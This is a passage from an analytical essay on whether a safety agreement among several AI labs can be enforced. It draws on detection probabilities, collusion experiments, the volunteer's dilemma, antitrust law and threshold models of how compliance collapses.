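Leaks from inside a lab could raise the chance of detection, p. With six labs and an 18% chance of a leak at each, p would rise from 46% to 56% if rivals are independent, and from 34% to 45% if they share a fixed budget. Only the increase with independent rivals would bring p up to the 48% threshold. If the same workforce were spread over 14 labs, the chance of a leak at each would fall to 8%, so leaks would raise p by less.

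A larger inspection budget would help more. If the number of visits grew with the number of labs, inspectors would keep the 30% chance of detecting each lab that they have in a group of six. With 14 labs, p would then be 64% with independent rivals and 34% with rivals on a fixed budget. Both are below the 69% threshold for 14 labs when a breakout wins everything.

All these numbers rest on invented inputs, including the two visits and the 5% chance that a rival notices, so the pattern is more useful than the percentages. Small groups do well in every column, and large groups do well only if their members are independent observers and a secret lead isn't decisive.

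### Do larger groups cooperate less in experiments?

Market experiments give some evidence on the stakes, though not on secrecy. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001; journal version 2004) compared markets of two, three, four and five companies under the same conditions. Participants chose how much to produce, as in the milder cartel example, and earned more if they all limited production. Pairs sometimes colluded to do this. Groups of three mostly produced what theory predicts when each company pursues only its own profit. Groups of four or five never colluded, and typically produced at least that much.

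Later work supports the pattern. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined earlier studies with two new experiments on 368 participants. Collusion fell when the number of companies rose from two to three, and fell again from three to four. Earlier studies hadn't been able to confirm the second drop. The effect of group size seems to persist even when people have more time. In markets that ran for 1,200 periods, pairs slowly learned to collude, but no group of four did so permanently.

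The fall is steeper than the cartel arithmetic would suggest. In the milder example, going from two companies to four raises the minimum discount factor only from 0.53 to 0.61. People in larger groups also have to rely on more partners. If each partner independently has a 90% chance of cooperating, a member of a pair can be 90% sure that the other will cooperate, but a member of a group of six can be only 59% sure that all five others will.

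In most of these experiments, adding a company also changes how much each one gains by cooperating or cheating, so the number of companies may not be the direct cause. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* attributes the effect to those changed incentives, or to how obvious the cooperative choice is, rather than to the number itself. If that is right, six labs with a lot to lose could cooperate better than three with little to lose, and the terms of an agreement would matter more than how many labs join it.

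The size of the effect also varies with the setting. *Market Concentration* reviews a 2014 experiment in which pairs colluded more often than groups of three when participants couldn't communicate, but the difference was not statistically significant among managers. *How Much Collusion*, a meta-analysis of more than 100 papers and about 700 experimental settings, places each result on a scale from full competition to the most profitable outcome for the group, so that markets with different prices and rules can be compared. It also examines how features of the experiments interact, since communication can change how a group of a given size behaves.

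AI labs can talk to each other. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, compared experimental markets in which price-setting companies either could or could not communicate. Communication raised profits whatever the number of companies, and medium-sized groups benefited most. That is encouraging for an agreement among about half a dozen labs, although labs would find it harder to prove they were cooperating than to promise it.

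None of these markets tests whether detection deters secret cheating, because participants normally learn after each round what the others did, or at least the total output. A cheater is exposed almost at once, as if p were close to 100%. If groups of four struggle to cooperate even then, AI labs that can hide their work should find it harder still. But the participants also have no inspectors, contracts or regulators, and they face no catastrophe if cooperation fails.

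### Games about an AI race

Experiments on AI races are closer to the subject, but so far offer less evidence about the effect of the number of labs. Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play as two competing AI companies. Each round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. The company in front won a prize of 100, but could then lose everything. This risk rose with how often it had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

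Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if they were behind or if their opponent had just done so. Domingos and Han found this in exploratory analysis, not in their planned comparisons. They also caution that real races involve many actors, and that in their game a company's risk-taking endangers only itself.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to three, four and five companies, but only language models played the larger versions. The study ran 180 races with two small OpenAI models, for a total of 6,120 decisions.

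| Companies in the race | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Both models took the most risks in groups of four, and neither took steadily more risks as the group grew. Group size made far less difference than the choice of model or the instructions. When Pham and colleagues told models to play as more or less risk-loving executives, the share of unsafe choices changed by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

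Pham and colleagues decline to attribute the results to group size, with good reason. Adding a company also lengthened the prompt and changed the payoffs. If every company chose safe development, each earned 0.33 per round in a group of three, earned nothing in a group of four, and lost 0.2 in a group of five. Each combination of model, risk level and group size also had only ten races, and there were no comparable races with two companies.

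It is also uncertain how well the players understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round had changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Stronger models would probably do better, but they might also play differently.

In both versions of the game, every player sees what the others chose once a round is over, so a company can't hide the risks it takes. A test of deterrence would need to let companies conceal unsafe choices, expose those choices with a known probability, and vary that probability separately from the number of players.

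## Who acts when a lab is caught?

In the market experiments, a player who saw a partner cheat could easily respond in the next round. Labs would find it harder to respond. The cheater's loss if caught, l, comes entirely from what others do after the discovery.

Let s be the chance that somebody responds to a detected defection. If nobody responds, the cheater keeps its gain, so detection deters only when ps ≥ g/(g + l). In Gan's example, where the threshold is 32%, a 50% chance of a response means p must reach 64%. If s is below 32%, even perfect inspection is not enough to deter cheating.

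### The sanctioning problem

Axelrod and Keohane, the political scientists whom Gan credits with the presumption in favour of small groups, wrote in 1985 about agreements that members have to enforce by retaliating themselves. They called the difficulty of doing so the sanctioning problem, and it takes three forms:

- Members can't tell who cheated.
- They know who cheated but can't aim their retaliation. The Hanseatic League, a group of trading cities, couldn't reach the English privateers who robbed its ships, so it retaliated against English merchants and made the conflict worse.
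- They could punish the cheater, but no member has enough reason to. Britain's devaluation of the pound in 1931 hurt many countries, yet no single government found it worthwhile to spend its own resources on reversing it.

The political scientist Kenneth Oye, writing in the same journal issue, pointed out that retaliation works well between two parties because it falls only on the cheater. In a larger group, a member who retaliates by breaking the rules also hurts everyone who kept them.

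Suppose punishing a cheater costs $100 million and restores compliance worth $300 million to the other labs in total. A single rival would gain a net $200 million by punishing the cheater. If five rivals share the benefit equally, each gets $60 million, so none will pay for the punishment alone. They could split the cost and all come out ahead, but they would have to agree to do so. With 13 rivals, each gets about $23 million.

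### Waiting for someone else to accuse

Accusing a cheater is easier than punishing it, and one accuser may be enough. But an accuser may reveal how it got its information, face a lawsuit or invite scrutiny of its own conduct. Each lab may therefore prefer to leave the accusation to another, just as it may prefer to leave the watching to another. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem, the volunteer's dilemma, in 1985.

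Suppose N rivals all have the same evidence. If any of them makes it public, each gains b, but an accuser also loses c, a quarter of b.

- A rival that accuses gets 0.75b for certain.
- A rival that stays silent gets b, unless all the others stay silent too, in which case it gets nothing.
- Let q be the chance that any one rival stays silent. The two choices are equally good when q^(N − 1) = 0.25.
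- The chance that nobody accuses is q^N, or **0.25^(N/(N − 1))**.

| Labs | Possible accusers (N) | Chance that each accuses | Chance that nobody does | p needed to reach a 32% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 32% |
| 3 | 2 | 75% | 6% | 34% |
| 6 | 5 | 29% | 18% | 39% |
| 14 | 13 | 11% | 22% | 41% |

The chance that no lab speaks up approaches 25% as the group grows, so most of the increase comes with the first few extra labs. How much a lab loses by speaking up matters more than the size of the group. In the earlier example of watching, where the loss was half the benefit, the chance that none of five rivals acted was 42%.

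An 18% chance that no lab acts on a finding could be enough to undermine deterrence. With six labs, two inspections per period and rivals on a fixed monitoring budget, the chance of exposure, p, was 34%, just enough to deter. If findings lead to exposure only when a lab acts on them, that chance falls to 28%, which is too low.

The calculation assumes that the rivals are identical, decide at the same time and can't talk to one another. If only one rival has the evidence, it will accuse, because nobody else can. An inspector might therefore get less response by sending a finding to five labs at once than by sending it to one. Labs that can talk could appoint an accuser in advance. This arrangement is also stable, because the appointed lab does best to accuse if it expects the others to stay silent. Without such a plan, labs might wait for one another to go first until a response would no longer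 help.

Experiments only partly support the theory. In Axel Franzen's 1995 experiment with groups of two to 101 people, about two-thirds of people in pairs volunteered, compared with roughly 20 to 35% in groups of seven or more. But if each of seven people has a 25% chance of volunteering, at least one will do so 87% of the time, about as often as in a pair. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith reported in 2017 that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that the largest groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer.

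John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 bystander experiment shows a similar pattern. When students heard someone apparently having a seizure, 85% of those who thought they were alone went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear. If five people each independently had a 31% chance of helping, at least one would help 84% of the time. So larger groups may be more likely to produce an accuser than Diekmann's formula implies. But companies with lawyers probably calculate more carefully than students do, and may behave more as the formula predicts.

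### Evidence that doesn't name the cheater

Sometimes the evidence points to a violation but not to a particular lab. For example, someone might anonymously release a model that no lab could have trained within the agreed limits, or chipmakers might have sold more chips than all the labs together have declared.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members agree to restrict production but can each see only their own output and the market price. A low price could mean that someone produced too much or that demand was weak. The members can't tell who, if anyone, cheated, so they agree on a trigger price. Whenever the price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time, then resume the agreement.

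A cartel member that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. If the trigger and length of the war are set correctly, cheating is unprofitable. Price wars still happen because demand is sometimes weak. Every member can work out that nobody cheated, but they have to fight anyway, because otherwise the threat of a price war would no longer deter cheating.

In one of Green and Porter's examples, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and each price war lasts ten weeks. The companies therefore spend about a fifth of the time punishing one another even though none of them has cheated. Green and Porter note that these figures are close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel in the 1880s.

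A trigger of this kind gets weaker as the group grows, like the single alarm in Sugaya and Wolitzky's argument. Suppose each lab's use of computing power varies randomly around its quota, and inspectors see only the total. They set the alarm to go off by chance in 5% of periods, and each alarm suspends the agreement for a while. A cheater exceeds its quota by two standard deviations of a single lab's use.

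| Labs (n) | Chance of an alarm if one lab cheats | Increase caused by cheating | Loss from suspension needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 36 points | 2.8 |
| 6 | 20% | 15 points | 6.5 |
| 14 | 13% | 8 points | 12 |

In a larger group, each lab has less influence over whether the agreement survives, and therefore less reason to behave.

The labs could instead punish one suspect chosen at random. But a cheater among six suspects would then be punished only 17% of the time, even if the alarm never misses, which is below the 32% threshold. A clue that narrowed the suspects to two would raise this to 50%. In a large group, inspectors may deter more cheating by identifying cheaters than by sounding more alarms.

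Suspending a safety agreement is also riskier than starting a price war. A cartel can raise its prices again after ten weeks, but labs can't easily undo ten weeks of unrestricted AI development.

### When punishment hurts the punishers

Even when everyone knows who cheated, the labs may prefer to forgive. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a payoff table to illustrate the case for racing, which it later rejects. Two competitors get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A competitor that discovers cheating therefore does better to race too, getting 2 instead of 0. But if the cheater offers to stop, the competitor gets 3 a round by accepting and 2 by continuing to race.

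The economist Scott Barrett studied the same temptation in environmental treaties. In 1994 he showed that, in a standard model, a treaty with no outside enforcer can attract many members only if it achieves little more than they would achieve separately. In a 1999 version of the argument, he asked whether countries would carry out their threats.

In a simple version, a lab that complies with the limits loses c and gives a benefit b to every lab, including itself. If all n labs comply, each gets nb − c. After a violation, the cheater makes amends by complying for one period while the others ignore the limits.

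- The punishers get b each, from the cheater's restraint.
- If they forgive the cheater and everyone complies, they get nb − c each.
- They are willing to punish only if b ≥ nb − c, which means **n ≤ 1 + c/b**.

If a lab loses 5b by holding back, this threat can support an agreement among up to six labs, but six labs would gain only b each from it. If a lab loses only 2b, six labs would gain 4b each. But the others would then get b each while punishing a cheater, instead of 4b, so they would forgive the cheater, and the threat can support an agreement among at most three labs. A large group's threat to suspend its agreement becomes less believable as the group gains more from the agreement. Barrett concluded that countries may have to choose between a deep agreement among a few and a shallow one among many.

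In 2008, Camilla Froyn and Jon Hovi found a way around this limit by letting only some members punish. In the six-lab example with a cost of 2b, suppose that two labs ignore the limits for one period while the other three and the cheater comply. The two punishers get 4b each, as much as if they forgave, so they have no reason to abandon the threat. The cheater gets 2b instead of 4b, and this loss offsets the b it gained by cheating if it cares at least half as much about the next period as about this one. The labs would have to choose the two punishers in advance, and the other three would have to accept a loss while those two raced.

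Gan's example suggests that some labs, but not all, would respond to a breakout that is still under way. Suppose there are six labs, those that race share control of the technology equally, and the chance of catastrophe stays at 40% once two or more race. The first rival to restart gets a payoff of 1.0, compared with 0.6 if it stays out. The second gets 0.6, compared with 0.4. The third gets 0.4 either way, and the fourth does better by staying out. Because only two or three of the five rivals race, the cheater does better than if all five did, and the threshold rises from 63% to between 68% and 73%.

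If the cheater stops, however, all six can return to the pause, which is worth 1.3 to each. A lab that expected this would lose almost nothing by trying to cheat. The others could preserve some of the threat by forgiving the cheater only if it met conditions, such as deleting the forbidden model and accepting tighter inspection.

### What could happen to the cheater

Not every penalty depends on the other labs.

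| Response | Do the labs have to act together? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | No, one accuser with good evidence is enough | The accuser pays the cost, and the cheater can dispute the evidence |
| Loss of customers | No, customers decide separately | The forbidden model may be the one they want |
| Loss of staff | No, employees can resign one at a time | Those who stay may own valuable shares |
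| Regulators' fines | No | Fines are small, and voluntary promises may fall outside the law |
| Refusal of chips | No, if the cheater depends on one supplier | Chips that the cheater already has keep working |
| Refusal of cloud service | No, but other providers have to refuse too | Some labs own their data centres |
| Boycott by the other labs | Yes | It may be illegal |
| Resuming the race | No, but the threat is stronger if several do | It endangers everyone |

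Publicity matters partly because customers, employees and regulators can't react to a violation they haven't heard about. Their reactions also depend on how much they care. For example, a business that relies on a lab's model for its daily work may be slow to leave over a broken promise about training.

### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law makes joint punishment harder. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without considering their benefits. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

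Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies this to four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which labs pause development when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

- If each lab decides separately to pause, there is little legal risk, because there is no agreement.
- If the labs sign a contract to pause, the risk is considerable, because a court may see an agreement to restrict output.
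- If each lab separately promises a shared auditor that it will pause when any lab's model fails, the arrangement may still look like a joint restriction. An independent auditor and objective tests would help the labs argue for the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the pause, the labs don't violate antitrust law by obeying it.

Competitors who jointly punish a cheater by refusing to deal with it may be organising an illegal boycott. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers whose members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Court held that the boycott would be illegal even if the copying was too. It was more lenient in 1985 towards a purchasing cooperative that had expelled a member, holding that such expulsions were not automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. If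 a body included most frontier labs, or controlled access to chips, its expulsions might well be automatically illegal.

A good motive may not help much. In 1978 the Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competition on price would endanger public safety.

On September 18, 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their main evidence was that the other companies' leaders had publicly agreed with an essay by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on the day it appeared. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Amodei had written that some useful forms of coordination would be legally challenging and need government support.

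Members of Congress proposed exemptions before the essay appeared. In June, Representative Latta offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would have let companies share information about serious AI risks and coordinate to delay or limit AI, if they first notified the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission.

In July, Senators Schiff and Banks introduced a similar bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which requires notice only to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill at one stage of the negotiations.

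The Senate bill is clearer about making an agreement than about enforcing one. Its section on sharing information excludes boycotts, but its section on agreements to delay or limit AI does not, so labs might argue that cutting off a cheater's chips limits its training. They would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that reducing the risk was essentially their only purpose, which would be difficult when the target is a competitor whose customers they want. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop them, and would need to show that their actions were likely to increase the overall risk.

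The Trump administration has been sceptical of AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later described the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse.

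Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The lawyer Evan Miller is more optimistic, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves labs more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

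Antitrust guidance may come too late for labs to punish a cheater. Companies can ask the Justice Department or the FTC to review a plan, but the answer often takes months, according to an article in Just Security. That could use up most of the time that Gan's example leaves for a response. Labs could ask for approval of a list of penalties before anyone cheats, which would leave less to decide afterwards. Even then, private plaintiffs could sue, and under the Sherman Act they can generally recover three times their losses.

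Competing harder is the most dangerous response for everyone, and antitrust law restricts it least because no lab needs permission to do it.

### Punishers who can act alone

A regulator avoids most of these problems. It doesn't have to wait for the labs to agree, and it can order a pause without creating a cartel. It also has reason to act even if each lab would gain only a little. If the regulator always responds, s is 100% regardless of the number of labs.

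Federal authorities already have some power. As Nolan reported, export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks. The FTC has also opened an investigation into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to an unnamed official cited in Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026). But the White House Accord has no stated penalties, and it is uncertain whether an agency could punish a lab merely for exceeding a limit it had accepted voluntarily.

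The penalties under discussion are also small. A draft federal bill would let licensed auditors look for critical safety incidents and fine developers $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Fines for 1,000 violations would equal the gain from a secret lead worth $1 billion.

A supplier that the labs share could do more damage. Nvidia could refuse new chip orders from a cheater, and a cloud provider could stop serving it. American law generally lets a company choose its customers if it acts alone. But if the other labs asked Nvidia to cut off a competitor, a court might treat the refusal as part of a boycott.

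Refusing to supply a caught lab costs the supplier less as the number of labs grows. With six equally large customers, turning one away costs 17% of sales, and with 14 it costs 7%. If chips are scarce, the supplier can sell them to another customer and may lose nothing.

But suppliers have no obvious duty to enforce a safety agreement, and some have reasons not to. Nvidia, for example, has invested in several labs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services but also develop their own models, so they might use enforcement as an excuse to weaken a competitor. Google also designs its own chips, so suppliers would struggle to punish it.

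Governments may also hesitate to punish a lab if there are few of them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its criminal conviction in 2002, leaving four large international firms. Three years later, KPMG, one of the four, admitted to helping clients evade taxes. The Justice Department postponed prosecution in return for $456 million and changes at the firm, and many observers thought the department feared reducing the four to three. A government that relied on two or three labs for its own AI might hesitate for the same reason. With 14 labs, it could shut one down more easily, provided the lab was within its jurisdiction. An American regulator can't fine a Chinese lab that does no business in the United States.

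## Will the other labs keep complying after one is caught?

When one lab is caught cheating, the others have to decide how to respond to it and whether to keep complying themselves. A conditional complier is a lab that complies only while enough others do. If most labs are conditional compliers, one discovery can start a cascade in which each departure leads another lab to leave. The prospect of a cascade may deter labs from cheating, but one lab's violation, or a mistaken report of one, could also end the agreement for everybody.

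### The smallest group worth belonging to

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling studied choices that depend on what other people do, such as whether to wear a helmet in ice hockey. He defined k as the size of the smallest group whose members gain by restraining themselves even if nobody else does.

In the simple treaty example from earlier, a lab that complies loses c and gives a benefit b to every lab, including itself. If k labs comply, each of them gets kb − c. If the agreement collapses, each gets nothing. Suppose c is 2.5b.

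| Labs complying, out of six | Payoff to each that complies | Payoff to each that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.5b | – |
| 5 | 2.5b | 5b |
| 4 | 1.5b | 4b |
| 3 | 0.5b | 3b |
| 2 | −0.5b | 2b |

Here k is three. When inspectors catch one of the six labs, the other five still do better by complying than they would if the agreement collapsed, and the same would be true of four or three. But each lab does better by leaving if the others stay, so the agreement might lose members until only three remain. Those three have a reason to stay, because if one leaves, the other two would lose by continuing and so quit as well. The lab that left gains 1.5b for one period and then loses 0.5b in every later period, so it gains nothing overall if it values the next period at least 75% as much as this one.

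If k stays at three, a group of 14 can lose eleven members and still be worth belonging to. Schelling showed that k may also grow with the group, depending on its members' goal. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to cover its cost, however many others use it. Whalers who limit their catch have a harder problem, because enough whalers who don't can ruin the hunting for everyone. In another of his examples, a harbour clogs when more than 40 vessels use it. If 90 of 100 owners agree to sail a third of the time, they put 30 vessels on the water at once, the other ten bring the total to 40, and the harbour stays clear. With 120 owners, all of them have to join.

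An agreement to pay for shared inspectors resembles the lighthouse. If the inspectors cost $100 million and are worth $30 million to each lab, any four labs gain by splitting the bill. A limit on dangerous development is closer to whaling, since the harm comes from the labs that ignore it. Suppose the others can tolerate one such lab but not two, whatever the size of the group. Then k, the number of labs that must comply, is five in a group of six and 13 in a group of 14. If each lab independently has a 5% chance of defecting, the chance that two or more defect is 3% in the group of six and 15% in the group of 14.

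### Why the average lab is a poor guide

Schelling's k indicates whether a smaller group would still be worth having, but whether the labs stay depends on how each reacts to the departures before it. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. (This is not the deterrence threshold.) In a crowd of 100 with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 follows, and eventually everybody riots. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the person who broke the window.

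If inspectors catch one of six labs cheating, the other five can all end up leaving the agreement. This happens if their thresholds, the number of labs that must have cheated or left before each one leaves, are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first departure brings the total to two, which makes the next lab leave, and so on until no lab remains. If the second threshold is 3 instead of 2, only one lab leaves. The total is then two, which is below the thresholds of the four remaining labs, so they keep complying.

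| Exits or violations that make each of the five leave | Average | Labs out at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 1 |

The labs in the bottom row give up most quickly on average, yet all five stay because none of them will be the first to follow the cheater. A survey showing that labs were "mostly willing to comply" would therefore be of little use in predicting whether their agreement could survive a scandal. That would require knowing how many labs would leave after one violation, how many after two, and so on.

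The number of labs also matters, but its effect depends on whether labs in larger groups tolerate more exits before leaving the agreement themselves. Suppose there are n labs, and the number of exits that makes each one leave is equally likely to be any number from 1 to n − 1. The chance that one violation brings down the whole agreement is then (1/n) × (n/(n − 1))^(n − 1), which falls as n grows. If labs instead leave after between one and five exits regardless of the size of the group, the chance rises as n grows.

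| Labs (n) | Chance of total collapse if thresholds grow with the group | Chance if thresholds stay between 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 12% |
| 6 | 41% | 41% |
| 10 | 26% | 83% |
| 14 | 19% | 94% |

Larger groups also have more violations that could start a cascade. If inspectors have a 5% chance of catching any given lab in a year, they catch at least one in 14% of years with three labs, 26% with six and 51% with 14. If thresholds grow with the group, the yearly chance of total collapse is about 10% for all three sizes. If thresholds don't grow, it is 2% with three labs, 11% with six and 48% with 14. These estimates of collapse ignore years with several violations. It is unclear which assumption fits AI labs better. A lab worried about one particular competitor may not care how many others are still complying.

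A chain of departures that has stopped can also start again. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, repeated Granovetter's calculations with people who sometimes act before others have reached their threshold, or fail to act after. A little of this randomness let cascades cross gaps that would otherwise have stopped them, especially in large groups. In the middle row of the table above, if any one of the four remaining labs left for an unrelated reason, such as a change of chief executive, the rest would follow. If each has a 3% chance of leaving this way per quarter, the agreement has a 52% chance of collapsing within 18 months. Randomness can also reverse departures. Macy and Evtushenko let people who had joined in drop out again, and a lab that left in a panic might likewise return if most of the others stayed.

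One lab's departure doesn't necessarily make the others more likely to leave. In the six-lab version of Gan's example, each restart makes the next one less attractive, so the restarts stop after two or three. A cascade requires labs to feel more pressure to leave as others go, for example because their investors will tolerate falling behind one competitor but not four.

### Leaders and laggards

So far every lab has counted equally. Schelling noted that a participant with twice the usual influence on others, and twice the usual sensitivity to them, can count as two people. If the leading lab counts as two, the outcome in the middle row of the table depends on which lab cheats. When a laggard cheats, the chain ends after two labs have stopped complying. When the leader cheats, the count starts at two, the lab with a threshold of 1 brings it to three, and all the other labs follow.

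Gan's contest formula gives a rough idea of the difference. In the formula, a 12-month lead multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by about 2.5. Suppose the other labs are level with each other, the cheater starts either 12 months ahead of them or 12 months behind, and cheating gains it six months.

| Labs (n) | Cheater | Each other lab's chance of winning before | After | Share of its chance lost |
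|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Laggard | 18.5% | 17.7% | 4% |
| 6 | Leader | 13.4% | 11.3% | 16% |
| 14 | Laggard | 7.5% | 7.3% | 2% |
| 14 | Leader | 6.5% | 5.9% | 8% |

With 14 labs, a laggard's violation harms each of the others so little that they would be foolish to abandon a valuable agreement over it. They might reasonably penalise the laggard and keep complying. A violation by the leader is harder to overlook, however many labs there are.

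But this considers only competitive position. A laggard that skipped its safety tests could still cause a catastrophe that hit every lab, and a laggard that published a dangerous model's trained parameters could not take them back. The other labs can tolerate a violation by a small lab only if the violation itself is small, and a lab's rank doesn't determine how much harm its violation could do.

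### Fear of collapse as a deterrent

If every lab knows that a single violation would bring down the agreement, each has a strong reason not to commit one. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows that fear of such a collapse can sustain cooperation even in a community whose members change partners over time and know only what has happened to them personally.

*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) describes how one person's cheating can end cooperation across a group. In each period, people pair off at random without recognising one another, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. Everyone cooperates at first, but anyone who meets a cheater cheats from then on. The number of cheaters can double each period, until the whole group is cheating and the person who started it has nobody left to exploit. If the members are patient enough, this prospect deters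 them all from cheating in the first place.

This threat weakens only slowly as the group grows, because the number of cheaters can double every period. Cheating takes at least three periods to spread through a group of six, four for a group of 14 and seven for a group of 100. Wolitzky shows that the patience required depends on the logarithm of the group's size. In the fixed-information models discussed earlier, it depends on the size itself.

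A fragile threat can also be hard to believe, because someone who has just met a cheater may prefer to keep cooperating for a while rather than speed up the collapse. Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) solves this problem by making the collapse less severe. For example, everyone occasionally starts cooperating again in response to a public random signal. If the collapse is just severe enough that an honest person is indifferent between starting one and continuing to cooperate, a person who sees that cheating has already begun will always join in. The restarts also limit the damage from mistakes, so the system can remain nearly efficient if mistakes are rare.

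Two of Wolitzky's objections bear on how many labs an agreement can hold. The first is that Ellison's result on errors applies to a group of fixed size as mistakes become very rare, but not to a group that grows while each member keeps making mistakes at the same rate. The second is that if each member has even a small, fixed chance of being someone who cheats whatever happens, cooperation among strangers fails once the group is large enough, however patient the other members are. If that chance is 5% per lab, a lab in a group of six has a 23% chance of sharing the agreement with at least one such cheater, and a lab in a group of 14 has a 49% chance. A lab protects less by complying when another lab is more likely to wreck the agreement.

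AI labs know one another, and news of a violation could reach all of them on the same day. Cooperation could therefore collapse faster than in these models, but the threat of collapse is also less necessary. Wolitzky concludes that large groups probably depend on penalties aimed at individuals, which require much more information about who did what. Members can supply some of that information through gossip, by telling each partner what they think of everyone else. The equivalent for labs would be a shared record of each lab's compliance, which an inspector could keep.

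### When the accusation is wrong

The threat that all labs will stop complying if one cheats works without harm only if nobody ever carries it out. But inspectors and rivals make mistakes. Suppose each lab has a 5% chance per year of facing a false accusation that the others believe, and the agreement ends after any believed violation.

| Labs (n) | Years with at least one false accusation | Average wait for the first | Chance of three years without one |
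|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10.3 years | 74% |
| 6 | 26% | 3.8 years | 40% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 years | 21% |
| 14 | 51% | 2.0 years | 12% |

Under this rule, an agreement among ten honest labs would probably not last three years. This also weakens deterrence, because a lab that cheats in a group of ten gives up only about a quarter as many expected years of cooperation as one that cheats in a pair. The threat of collapse is therefore least useful in large groups, where agreements are also most likely to collapse by accident.

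In a large group, a lab that wants to leave would also find it easier to justify leaving. It needs only one plausible accusation against any other lab, and it would be more likely to find one among 13 rivals than among five.

The labs could reduce false alarms by acting only when two independent reviews both find cheating. If each review had a 5% chance per year of wrongly condemning a given lab, at least one false alarm would occur in 1.5% of years with six labs and 3.4% with 14. But the second review would also clear some real cheaters. If it confirmed 80% of true findings, p in the earlier calculation for six labs would fall from 46% to 37% where rivals are independent observers, and from 34% to 27% where each divides a fixed amount of attention. Only the 37% figure is still above Gan's 32% threshold.

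### Responses short of collapse

The labs could suspend the agreement for three months after each accusation instead of ending it. On the assumptions in the table, if all the labs were honest, the agreement would be suspended about 6% of the time with six labs and 11% with 14. That is much better than permanent collapse, but the labs couldn't undo what they had developed during a suspension.

Some responses are easier to reverse. The labs, or a regulator, could require extra inspections of the accused lab, delay its next release or hold back its new chips until a review is finished. If the accusation is wrong, the lab has lost time and money, but the others have kept complying. The number of false accusations still rises with n, but each one harms one lab instead of all of them.

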